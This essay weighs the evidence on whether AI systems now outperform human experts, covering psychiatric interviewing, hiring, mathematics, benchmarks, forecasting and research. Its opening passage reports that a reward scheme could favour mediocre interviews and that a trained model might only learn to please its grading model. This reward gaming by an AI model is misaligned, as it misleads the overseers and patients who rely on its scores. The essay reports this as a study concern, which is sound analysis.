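The clinical score runs from 0 to 1 and covers diagnosis, treatment planning, communication, history-taking and the written notes. The reward is three times this score, minus 3 points for recommending a dangerous treatment, 2 for inventing facts and 1.5 for omitting a critical question. An otherwise good interview with a clinical score of 0.8 that omits a critical question earns 3 × 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.9. A mediocre interview with a score of 0.5 and no serious failure earns 1.5, so training favours the mediocre one.

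Training compares each interview's reward with those of other interviews for the same patient. If four interviews receive rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −3, their average is 0. Training then adjusts the network so that the choices made in the first two interviews become more likely and those in the last become less likely. It doesn't identify which sentence made the difference, but over thousands of patients it strengthens habits that tend to raise the reward, such as asking about earlier treatment.

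A model trained this way might only learn to get high scores from the model that grades it, so Schmidgall and colleagues tested it with people. Thirty-two psychiatrists played patients in text conversations. The trained model and the original one handled the same 60 cases, with at least 48 hours between the two interviews for each case. Another 15 psychiatrists graded the transcripts. Neither group knew which model had conducted which interview.

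The trained model received the higher total in 46 of the 60 pairs, or 76.7%. It averaged 3.04 out of 5 for clinical skill, where 3 means satisfactory, compared with 2.32 for the original model. The graders approved of its list of possible diagnoses in 68% of cases, up from 33%. They found its treatment recommendations comprehensive and appropriate in 47%, up from 27%.

The original model was a weak baseline. It typically sent eight messages before finishing, which is hardly enough for a psychiatric history, whereas the trained model typically sent 60. More importantly, no human clinician conducted the interview. Psychiatrists might average 4 on the same scale, or they might also score near 3 if they had to type. Without their score, 3.04 is little evidence of whether the model is close to an expert.

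The trained model also omitted at least one critical question in 60.6% of 127 further interviews with simulated patients, compared with 96.9% for the original model. Each case had a checklist of 7 to 12 items, and a single omission counted as a failure, so even a fairly thorough interviewer could fail often. An interviewer who independently covered each of ten items 91% of the time would omit at least one in about 61% of interviews (1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.61). Human psychiatrists presumably omit questions too, but the study did not measure how often.

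Its failures in emergencies are harder to excuse. The trained model failed to recommend sufficiently urgent care in 12.9% of 256 cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, mostly when the patient hid a crisis behind a harmless-sounding complaint. A filter that checks the model's messages can't catch these failures, because they come from questions the model never asked.

In the same study, a model scored interviews with simulated patients, and its scores, like the psychiatrists', showed that training had helped. But the improvement, relative to how much it varied between cases, was about three times as large in the model's scores (2.11 against 0.71). The simulation also hardly predicted which cases would improve, with a correlation of 0.09. If the same is true of *MentalHospital*, its ranking of experts above models may well be right, but the size of the gap could be quite wrong.

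### Interviews with volunteers

Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, tested AI interviewers on 101 adult volunteers in Iran. In their system, PsyCIDRA, one language model conducts the interview and another writes a diagnostic report from the transcript. The interviewing model keeps private notes on what it has covered and what is still unclear. It can also look up diagnostic criteria and psychologists' advice on situations such as a guarded answer. PsyCIDRA interviewed 49 volunteers, and the same model with simpler instructions interviewed the other 52. Each interview allowed at most 16 replies from the volunteer.

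Two psychologists read the transcripts without knowing which system had produced them, and decided whether each one supported a diagnosis. PsyCIDRA's conclusion matched theirs in 79.6% of its interviews, and the simpler system's in 65.4%. The extra tools seem to have made the interviews more pleasant but not more probing. The psychologists rated PsyCIDRA higher for rapport and conversational flow, and slightly lower for its diagnostic questions (3.53 out of 5, against 3.68 for the simpler system).

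Agreement of this kind cannot show what an interviewer failed to ask. If a man hears voices and PsyCIDRA never asks about them, the psychologists, who see only the transcript, will miss them too, and everyone may agree on the wrong diagnosis. A clinician would have to interview the same people separately to find such omissions, and no clinician did this.

Another part of the study allows an indirect comparison with people. To check whether their simulated patients were realistic, Mohammadi and colleagues had two psychology experts interview 30 of them, also with a limit of 16 exchanges. The experts' first diagnosis matched the intended one in 29 cases (97%). PsyCIDRA's matched for 83% of the 53 patients used while developing it, and for 60.5% of 81 new ones. The experts saw a different set of patients, which was easier because the 81 included many less common disorders. Still, people did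 better than the AI system, as in *MentalHospital*.

### What AI interviewers miss

A semi-structured interview depends on good follow-up questions, and some AI interviewers ask very few. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a voice version of GPT-4o interview 15 students about how they used AI. It used only about 5% of its 428 turns to ask for an example or more detail about something the student had said. The researchers had told it to ask one question at a time, yet 29% of the turns with a question contained several. Students often answered the first question and forgot the rest.

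Some students felt less social pressure with the machine but explained themselves less fully. This complicates the older finding that people admit to more on a computer. A patient might find it easier to tell a machine that he drinks, but say less about why.

Other models follow up more. In *The AI interviewer*, Panfilova, Bolshev and colleagues (2026) gave six models ten people's answers to 54 questions about their lives and let each model decide when to ask for more. Grok 4 followed up on nearly everything, GPT-5 Chat was more selective, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most empathic tone. Language models therefore don't always ask too few follow-up questions, and different instructions might also change how many they ask. But the human interviewers had asked only the 54 scripted questions, so there were no human follow-ups to compare with.

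Even a long interview with follow-ups may not reveal how somebody will act. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), language models interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour. They asked ten open questions and three to five follow-ups tailored to the answers. Each person then answered 25 questions about dilemmas, such as how to divide money or whether to put loyalty above honesty, and GPT-5 tried to predict the answers.

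| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |
| The full interview | 40.0% |
| No information about the person | 39.2% |

An hour of conversation thus did not measurably help GPT-5 predict participants' choices. Twenty-six of the participants also answered four fixed follow-up questions, and GPT-5 predicted their choices about as well with the tailored follow-ups as with the fixed ones. A second model searched the transcripts and, for 85% of the wrong predictions, found nothing that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. The interviews did contain some information about personality, since they helped GPT-5 identify participants' self-reported personality types.

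Su and colleagues did not test an expert interviewer, who might have learned no more. Their interviewer also wasn't trying to find out about dilemmas. The result hardly matters for a MINI interview about symptoms, but it matters more for a psychodynamic interview, because a pleasant hour full of stories could easily leave a person's inner conflicts unexplored.

### Job interviews and later outcomes

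Outside the clinic, researchers can sometimes avoid relying on experts to define the correct answers. The economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel did so in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. The experiment randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice system, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed all the interviews and decided whom to hire.

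AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than human interviews, 18% more applicants starting work, and 17% more still in the job after 30 days. These are relative increases, and the share of applicants who received an offer rose only from about 8.7% to 9.7%.

The last figure is the most useful because it suggests that the AI interviews didn't just make weak applicants look better. If recruiters had hired people they should have rejected, one would expect more of them to leave or lose the job early. But the number who started and the number who stayed a month rose by almost the same proportion, so people hired after an AI interview stayed about as often as the others. A month is a short time, though, and keeping a job isn't the same as being good at it.

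The transcripts suggest that the AI system did better because its interviews brought out more information relevant to the hiring decision. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly, and 78% of those who could choose picked the AI.

This is better evidence than any of the psychiatric studies, because it has real interviewees, random assignment, a very large sample and an outcome that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the interview. It also separates drawing out information from judging it, since people did all the judging. But the human comparators were recruiters doing routine interviews, who may have been tired or rushed, not the best interviewers in the world. Applicants also want to talk about their strengths, whereas a patient may be ashamed or unaware of what matters most.

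### Psychoanalytically trained interviewers

No published trial appears to compare an AI interviewer with psychoanalytically trained interviewers. The clinicians in the studies above were psychiatrists and psychologists doing general assessments. In studies of psychodynamic interviews, models have only rated or interpreted what a human interviewer had already obtained.

A trial comparing AI systems with expert interviewers would be feasible. Each patient could have two OPD interviews, one with an AI system and one with a certified interviewer, in random order. Raters who didn't know who had conducted each interview would score both transcripts, and researchers could later check which set of ratings better predicted, say, whether the patient dropped out of therapy. A text-based system would miss a long silence or a change of voice, so a fair trial would probably need speech and video.

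### Which parts of the claim hold up?

Computers "may already beat experts" is a cautious claim, and its plausibility depends on which part of the interviewer's work one has in mind.

It is plausible that AI systems can draw out information better than experts when the questions are fixed. In the job experiment, an AI system got more information out of people than human professionals did, but nobody has yet shown the same for a MINI or SCID interview with patients. When the interviewer has to notice a hint and pursue it, the evidence favours experts. They drew out more in *MentalHospital*, and GPT-4o rarely did what the clinician who pursued a hint of suicide for six messages did.

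In studies of recorded interviews, the best models rate the answers about as well as early-career clinicians, but these studies don't convincingly show that the models outperform senior experts.

In *MentalHospital*, experts ranked the diagnoses far better than the models did, even though machines should be good at combining ratings, given how well simple formulas have done it since the 1950s. This may be partly because the experts had gathered better information, so the comparison doesn't isolate skill at combining ratings. No one knows whether a model can write a better psychodynamic formulation than an analyst.

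Keeping someone's trust is the hardest part to judge from single conversations. Models express more sympathy in writing than busy clinicians do, and most job applicants were happy to talk to one. But trust in psychiatry also means that a patient comes back and later tells the interviewer what he concealed at first. In the DeepMind experiment, the psychiatrists who played patients also had a questionnaire about the working relationship, but they marked all of it as not applicable for 42% of the conversations. When they did answer it, the trained model scored no better than the original.

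An AI system may well outperform experts at a short interview with fixed questions, although no trial has settled this. For semi-structured interviews, the existing comparisons suggest that experts are still ahead. Most of these comparisons used simulated patients and models that developers have since improved on, so the gap may already be smaller.

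## At which cognitive tasks are people still clearly better?

People are still clearly better at open-ended research and at psychiatric interviews that need good follow-up questions, and probably at retaining what they learn over months. Few such tasks remain if machines only have to match the average person. The list is longer if they have to match experts, and nobody has made the comparison for a lot of expert work.

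The strongest general models in late 2026 come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on an index that combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule). This ranking doesn't show how the models compare with people, so the table uses results that include a human comparison, some of which are more than a year old.

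| Standing | Task | People compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines ahead of the best people | Chess | Grandmasters | Engines usually win fast games even without a rook |
| | Proving hard theorems | Mathematicians who had tried the same problem | Riemann Hypothesis, proved by a mathematician working with Claude, November 2026 |
| | Persuasion | Debate champions and professional canvassers | AI more persuasive, June 2026 |
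| Machines ahead of typical professionals | Self-contained office assignments | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | GPT-5.2 at least as good in 71% of comparisons, December 2025 |
| | Interviewing job applicants | Working recruiters | More hires who stayed a month, 2025 |
| Machines ahead of the average person only | Learning an unfamiliar game | The median tested person | GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels, September 2026 |
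| | Forecasting | The public and superforecasters | Models ahead of the public but behind superforecasters, October 2025 |
| | Expert exam questions | Specialists in their own fields | Specialists about 90%, best model 48%, February 2026 |
| | Naming unrelated words | 100,000 volunteers | GPT-4 above the average but below the better half |
| | Routine computer tasks | Computer science students | Roughly level, early 2026 |
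| People clearly ahead | Open-ended research | Authors of the original papers | Authors rejected both of the agents' papers, July 2026 |
| | Semi-structured psychiatric interviews | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Experts learned more and diagnosed better, 2026 |
| | Retaining new knowledge | A well-educated adult | GPT-5 scored zero, 2025 |

### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When the research group Epoch AI released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was solving 98% of a corrected version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that the model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to tell the best models apart.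 But the people who wrote these problems already knew the answers, so even a perfect score can't show that a model is better than all mathematicians. To show that, it would have to solve a problem that no mathematician has solved.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. The locations of these zeros describe how the prime numbers are distributed.

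Other people have checked this proof unusually thoroughly. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step, and it runs to 17 million lines. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), in which volunteers certified that the proof is correct. Dozens of them had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the steps, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false step.

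The volunteers also had to confirm that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis rather than a slightly different statement. They took the wording of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that wording. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge also claims a more general result, but the certificate covers only the classical hypothesis.

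Claude didn't do this alone. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In August, Anthropic had reported in a post on the zeta function that an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but raised the proven share of zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. It is unclear whether the November version could have succeeded without Alpöge. The result does show that a mathematician working with Claude solved a problem that had defeated generations of mathematicians.

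Another recent result is harder to interpret. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Scientific American reports that it solves the problem as written but relies on forcing, an outside push on the fluid, which is not part of the problem as many experts imagine it. The computing power probably cost millions of dollars, according to Smithsonian magazine. There is also a dispute about whether two human researchers deserve part of the credit.

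Claude translated the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely on its own and took 11 days, producing 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who since 2024 has led a human effort to do the same, called it an "extraordinary" achievement. Claude showed enormous speed and stamina, but people had found the proof in the 1990s.

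Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true. Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. He knows without calculating that 131 times 137 isn't four million, because two odd numbers can't have an even product. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard says that no human yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Nobody has explained it yet, though people may turn out to be better than machines at doing so.

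### Questions for specialists

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, from ancient inscriptions to the anatomy of birds. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), human experts score around 90% in their own fields. OpenAI's o1 had the best score, 8.3%, when the exam launched in January 2025. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4%.

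The low early scores were partly a result of how the organisers chose the questions. They gave every submission to leading models and removed it if any of them answered correctly (Texas A&M, 2026). About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions remained, and the organisers then selected from those. They did not remove questions that experts found easy. A low score on such an exam shows that people can find questions that models get wrong, but not that these questions are typical of expert work.

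The 90% also comes from many people. If the exam's 100 subjects were equally large, a specialist in Biblical Hebrew who got 90% in her own subject and nothing in the others would score 0.9% overall. So the models of February 2026 were far ahead of any one person on the whole exam, but probably behind the right specialist on most individual questions.

Artificial Analysis now ranks models on HLE-Diamond, a related test, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra. Both are much newer than Gemini 3 Deep Think, so the gap between models and specialists is probably smaller than it was in February and may have closed.

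### Learning an unfamiliar game

A chess engine plays millions of games before it is any good, whereas a person can pick up a simple new game in minutes. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this ability with small interactive games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games, but the best model scored about 0.5%.

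Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Language models don't automatically remember anything from one request to the next, so the harness determines what the model sees again. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning, and compresses it when the conversation gets long.

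Working with the Standard harness is like solving a puzzle over several hours while losing your memory every few minutes, with only your own notes to go by. If you forgot to write down that the blue key opens the left door, you would have to discover it again. The other harness returns your earlier train of thought, or at least a summary of it.

The 62.7% figure is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same harness. For comparing GPT-6 Astra with people, the 99.9% figure seems fairer, since people also remember what they thought a few minutes ago. The 99.9% result also cost less, at $19,000 for the whole test compared with $26,000.

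GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, partly by writing down each game's rules in a shorthand it invented. But a model could beat the median on every level and still lose to the best players.

### Persuasion and forecasting

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. One might expect people to keep their lead at this task, since persuasion is supposed to require a feeling for others.

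The donations are the more convincing result because people can easily tell a researcher they have changed their mind, but donating costs them money. The study is a preprint and has not yet been peer-reviewed. It also doesn't show how an AI system would do in negotiations that last for months, where a diplomat has to persuade the same suspicious person repeatedly and can lose that person's trust with a single lie.

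In forecasting, the last clear comparison still favoured the best people. ForecastBench asks people and models how likely future events are, then waits to see what happens. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecaster who gives an 80% chance to something that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

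*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate forecasts, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model. Lower scores are better, and the gap is roughly the difference between always giving a 72% probability to what ends up happening and always giving it 68%. Several models were already more accurate than the median forecast from ordinary members of the public.

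The institute also extended the trend in the models' scores and estimated that the models would catch up with superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The central date has now passed, but the estimate was an extrapolation, so this doesn't show that the models have caught up. GPT-4.5 is several generations old, so superforecasters may or may not still be ahead.

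### Creativity

The largest comparison of creativity, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), tested more than 100,000 people on a task in which each person names ten words that are as different from each other as possible. A computer measures how far apart the words are in meaning, based on how people use them in large amounts of text. For example, "cat, algebra, volcano" scores much higher than "cat, dog, hamster".

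GPT-4 did better than the average participant, but the more creative half of the participants averaged higher than any of the models, and the top 10% were even further ahead. People were also better at creative writing, such as haikus and very short stories.

The paper came out in January 2026, but GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other models were also old by then, so its results are poor evidence about the models of December 2026. Naming unrelated words is also only a small part of creativity. A novelist needs ideas that are unusual and fit together. GPT-4 could also raise its score just by following a hint to choose words with varied origins.

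More recent creative tests tend to compare models with each other. In the AA-3D benchmark, human graders judge interactive 3D scenes, and Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6.2 Astra 1318 points and Claude Fable 5.2 1271. These scores don't show whether a professional game designer would beat both. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra's writing as more direct and less generic than before, but that is a company's opinion of its own product. The most creative people are plausibly still ahead, but a study of GPT-4 is weak evidence about newer models.

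### Computer use and professional work

OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a computer with the mouse and keyboard, for example by editing a spreadsheet and emailing it. *OSWorld* (Xie et al., 2024) found that computer science students completed about 72% of the tasks. In early 2026, leading models reached roughly the same score on a corrected version of the test.

OSWorld 2.0 has different tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on it, at about 40 minutes per task, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. That is a clear improvement, but the 72.6% can't be compared with the students' similar score because they took the older test. These results also don't show how GPT-6 Astra compares with a competent office worker, though most employers would not be impressed by someone who averaged 40 minutes per task and failed more than a quarter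 of them.

GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark, provides a better human comparison for professional assignments. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience did assignments from their own jobs, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared their work with a model's without knowing which was which. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that graders rated GPT-5.2's work at least as good as the human's in 70.9% of comparisons, so they preferred the human's work in only 29.1%.

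This result supports the claim that typical professionals are still clearly better at few tasks, although OpenAI both designed the test and reported the results. More importantly, each assignment came with its instructions and files, whereas professionals often have to work out what the client needs, find out who has the information and notice halfway through that the plan won't work.

The newest results are for longer assignments, but they mostly compare models with each other. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 percentage points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks. The comparison is imperfect because Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's covers only 113.

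One of OpenAI's figures measures reliability. In AA-AnalystAgent, a model has to answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its accuracy on a single attempt must lie between 62.5%, if it always gets those questions right and never the rest, and about 91%, if every question is equally hard and the attempts are independent (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625). An employer would still have to check the work, unless human analysts turned out to be no better.

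When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it said that the model likely marked the onset of AGI (Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). None of the results above shows that the model outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which is the standard for AGI in OpenAI's charter. GDPval comes closest, but it covers separate assignments instead of whole jobs.

### Open-ended research

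People's clearest remaining lead over current AI systems is in research, although the evidence comes from only two cases. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An agent is a language model that can carry out a long series of actions by itself, such as writing and running programs. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results on their own questions and rejected both. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

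The researchers were well placed to judge, because they had spent months on the same questions, but they may also have preferred their own approach. NeurIPS rejects about three quarters of submissions, so two picked at random would both be rejected more than half the time (0.75² ≈ 0.56). The agents therefore did worse than these researchers, but not necessarily worse than a typical researcher.

AI systems can help prove the Riemann Hypothesis but can't write an acceptable conference paper. A likely reason is that Lean can immediately check whether a step in a proof is valid, so a model can try an enormous number of steps and keep those that work. No comparable tool can check whether an experiment is convincing or a result is interesting. Choosing what to do is also much of the work in open-ended research, whereas mathematicians had settled long ago what to prove in this case, and Alpöge helped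 choose the approach.

Models do better when someone else has defined the research task. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific workflows, and comes second to Claude Fable 5.2 on CritPt, a test of reasoning in physics. Both models are newer than the ones Kirgis and colleagues tested, so their experiment might turn out differently today.

### Easy questions, answered every time

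*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, tests whether a model can answer easy questions every time, whereas most benchmarks test whether it can solve hard ones. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variations. For one question, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. For another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

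Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, and they solved every family of prompts at least once. But when a model had to get a whole family right every time, the same five averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, this stricter rule lowered scores by between 7.6 and 80.1 percentage points.

Some drop is inevitable. A model that gets 97% of single answers right, with independent errors, would get four out of four right with probability

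0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89.

This would be the expected score if the model answered each of the four prompts once. But the exam requires it to answer each prompt correctly four times, for a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). If errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61.

The top five did far better than 61%, so their errors can't be independent. They must be concentrated on particular prompts, which a model gets wrong repeatedly while getting most others right every time. Testing a model beforehand is therefore useful to somebody who will use it for one repeated task, but asking the same model twice is unlikely to catch its errors.

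The ranking differs from the one for hard tasks.

| Model | Whole families right every time |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 models | 18.6% |

Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the Intelligence Index, failed more than a quarter of the families.

Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, attributes 31% of all wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% to miscounting objects, the two main types of visual error. The visual share is high partly because 316 of the 544 prompts include an image. But even if all the other errors came from text prompts, there would still be about twice as many visual errors per image prompt as errors per text prompt. Giving models more time to reason helped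 much less with pictures than with text. If a model miscounts the objects in a picture, its reasoning will start from the wrong number.

The exam doesn't establish that people are clearly better at these questions. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the 97.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The raters may have been careless, since counting a few mugs is easy for people whose jobs depend on it. But carelessness also causes human errors at work, so a fair comparison would have to include it.

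The choice of questions favoured people, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it in four attempts and at least three of the four human raters answered it correctly. Remarkably, the best models still beat the raters on single answers. We don't know how often a person would get all 16 answers in a family right. If people's errors were independent, the rate would be only 0.908¹⁶, or about 0.21, but someone who has understood the question and looks carefully will probably keep getting it right.

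Small error rates matter most when a model works without supervision. Rojas points out that they add up over the steps of a long task. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time would fail slightly more than half the time on a 23-step task in which every step has to be right (0.97²³ ≈ 0.496). People make mistakes too, but they often notice when something looks wrong and go back. A model that can do the same will do better than this estimate.

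### Scoring the whole range of abilities

Each of these tests covers one kind of task, but *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, scores AI systems across ten areas of ability, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%.

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Its lowest score was zero, for storing new long-term memories, the same as GPT-4's. It also did badly on speed (3 out of 10) and visual processing (4 out of 10), which fits the results of Humanity's First Exam a year later.

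Memory is a weakness of language models because using one normally doesn't change its network. A new employee who learns on Monday that a client hates phone calls will still know it in March, but a model can use that fact later only if somebody stores it and includes it in the model's input again. Better software for storing notes and earlier reasoning can hide much of this problem, as it did in ARC-AGI-3, though looking up notes is still different from gradually getting better at a job.

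The total has two limitations. Each area counts for at most 10%, so GPT-5's full marks for mathematics can't distinguish a good school-leaver from someone who could prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Adding up the areas also assumes that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A person who could never form a new memory would be unable to do most jobs, but a model with no marks for memory and full marks everywhere else would score 90%, which sounds nearly human.

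GPT-5 is more than a year old, and current models would surely score above 57%. But the pattern probably still holds, since models still have trouble with pictures and depend on outside software to remember things.

### Is "few" true yet?

It is close to true that machines surpass the average adult at nearly every cognitive task that takes a few hours at most and comes with all the necessary information. The average adult can't write a legal brief, prove a theorem or forecast elections as well as a language model, and it is doubtful whether people still lead even at easy questions on Humanity's First Exam. People still do better mainly at tasks that take weeks and depend on learning along the way, such as settling into a new job.

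This is less true of typical professionals. GDPval's graders preferred the professional's work in more than a quarter of comparisons a year ago, and newer models have probably reduced that share. But a professional's job also includes deciding which assignments are worth doing and remembering how earlier ones went, and hardly any benchmarks measure these abilities.

The claim is false, or at least premature, for the best people in each field. Machines have overtaken them at chess, and perhaps at persuasion and at proving theorems with some human direction. Leading researchers and expert psychiatric interviewers were still ahead in the latest tests. There is no good test comparing machines with the best novelists, teachers, negotiators and managers. Many tasks are untested in this way, and they can't be counted for either side.

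## Does success at chess predict success at other tasks?

Success at chess is good evidence that machines will surpass people at other tasks that have clear rules, can be scored quickly and are easy to practice many times. It is weak evidence about tasks without these features, such as running a company. General language models are better evidence about those tasks, but the skills they learn on one kind of task only sometimes carry over to others.

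People who generalise from chess usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Machines have mastered many tasks that people once thought required human intelligence.
2. Nothing important separates those tasks from the ones that remain.
3. So machines will probably master the remaining tasks too.

Russell Wald, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), stated a strong version of the first premise in a talk, saying that there were already "very few task categories where human ability surpasses AI" in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). His institute tracks benchmarks, so he presumably meant categories of benchmark. Even if Wald overstated the first premise, it is true of many tasks, but the second premise is much more doubtful.

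### What people predicted

In a 1957 lecture, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or statements about programs. They added that "in a visible future" machines would be able to handle the full range of problems that people can. Conversable Economist (2020), an economics blog, reprints long extracts from the lecture.

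The table sets two of these forecasts beside others by optimists and sceptics.

| Year | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell: a computer will be chess champion within ten years | It took 40 years |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell: a computer will discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra |
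| 1964 | Marvin Minsky: we may have a computer that can hold a reasonable conversation in ten years | It took almost 60 years |
| 1979 | Douglas Hofstadter: no program that can only play chess will beat everyone | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
| 1997 | Piet Hut: computers may need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go | It took about 20 years |
| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton: AI will outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | By 2021 programs matched radiologists on some kinds of scan, but not at the whole job |

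The optimists were usually right about what machines would do but badly wrong about when. Simon didn't regard this as much of a failure. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reported that he still stood by his forecasts with three years to go. In an email published as *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That is generous, since the chess forecast was out by a factor of four. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess expert who remembers laughing, justifiably, at that forecast when Simon made it.

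Hofstadter, one of the sceptics, thought that a program would need general intelligence to beat the best chess players, and would therefore be able to do other things too. Deep Blue won by searching, without any wider ability. This counts against the sceptics, but it also weakens chess as evidence that machines will surpass people at nearly every cognitive task. If chess doesn't require general intelligence, mastering it doesn't bring a machine much closer to mastering tasks that do.

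Arthur Samuel, who wrote a checkers program that learned to beat him, made a different mistake. Burck reports that Samuel thought a machine can't do anything until people have shown it how, so people would have to understand a skill better than the machine did. Burck imagined that a programmer who wanted a computer to write like Shakespeare would first have to work out what makes Shakespeare good, and then write rules several times as long as the plays. Language models write passable sonnets though no one has done this. Their developers instead supplied a training method and a huge number of examples.

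Counting successful predictions can also be misleading, because a forecast without a date can never be proved wrong. If machines still can't run companies in 2090, someone who said in 1957 that they would "in a visible future" can still say it will happen later. So the record supports "eventually" better than "soon", partly because "eventually" is so hard to refute.

### Which tasks get into the record

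Even a perfect record would be hard to generalise from, because nobody chooses the tasks at random. Suppose someone drew 30 cognitive tasks by lot and machines turned out to have mastered all of them. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every success rate was equally likely beforehand, gives the probability of success at another randomly drawn task after s successes in n trials:

(s + 1)/(n + 2) = 31/32 ≈ 97%.

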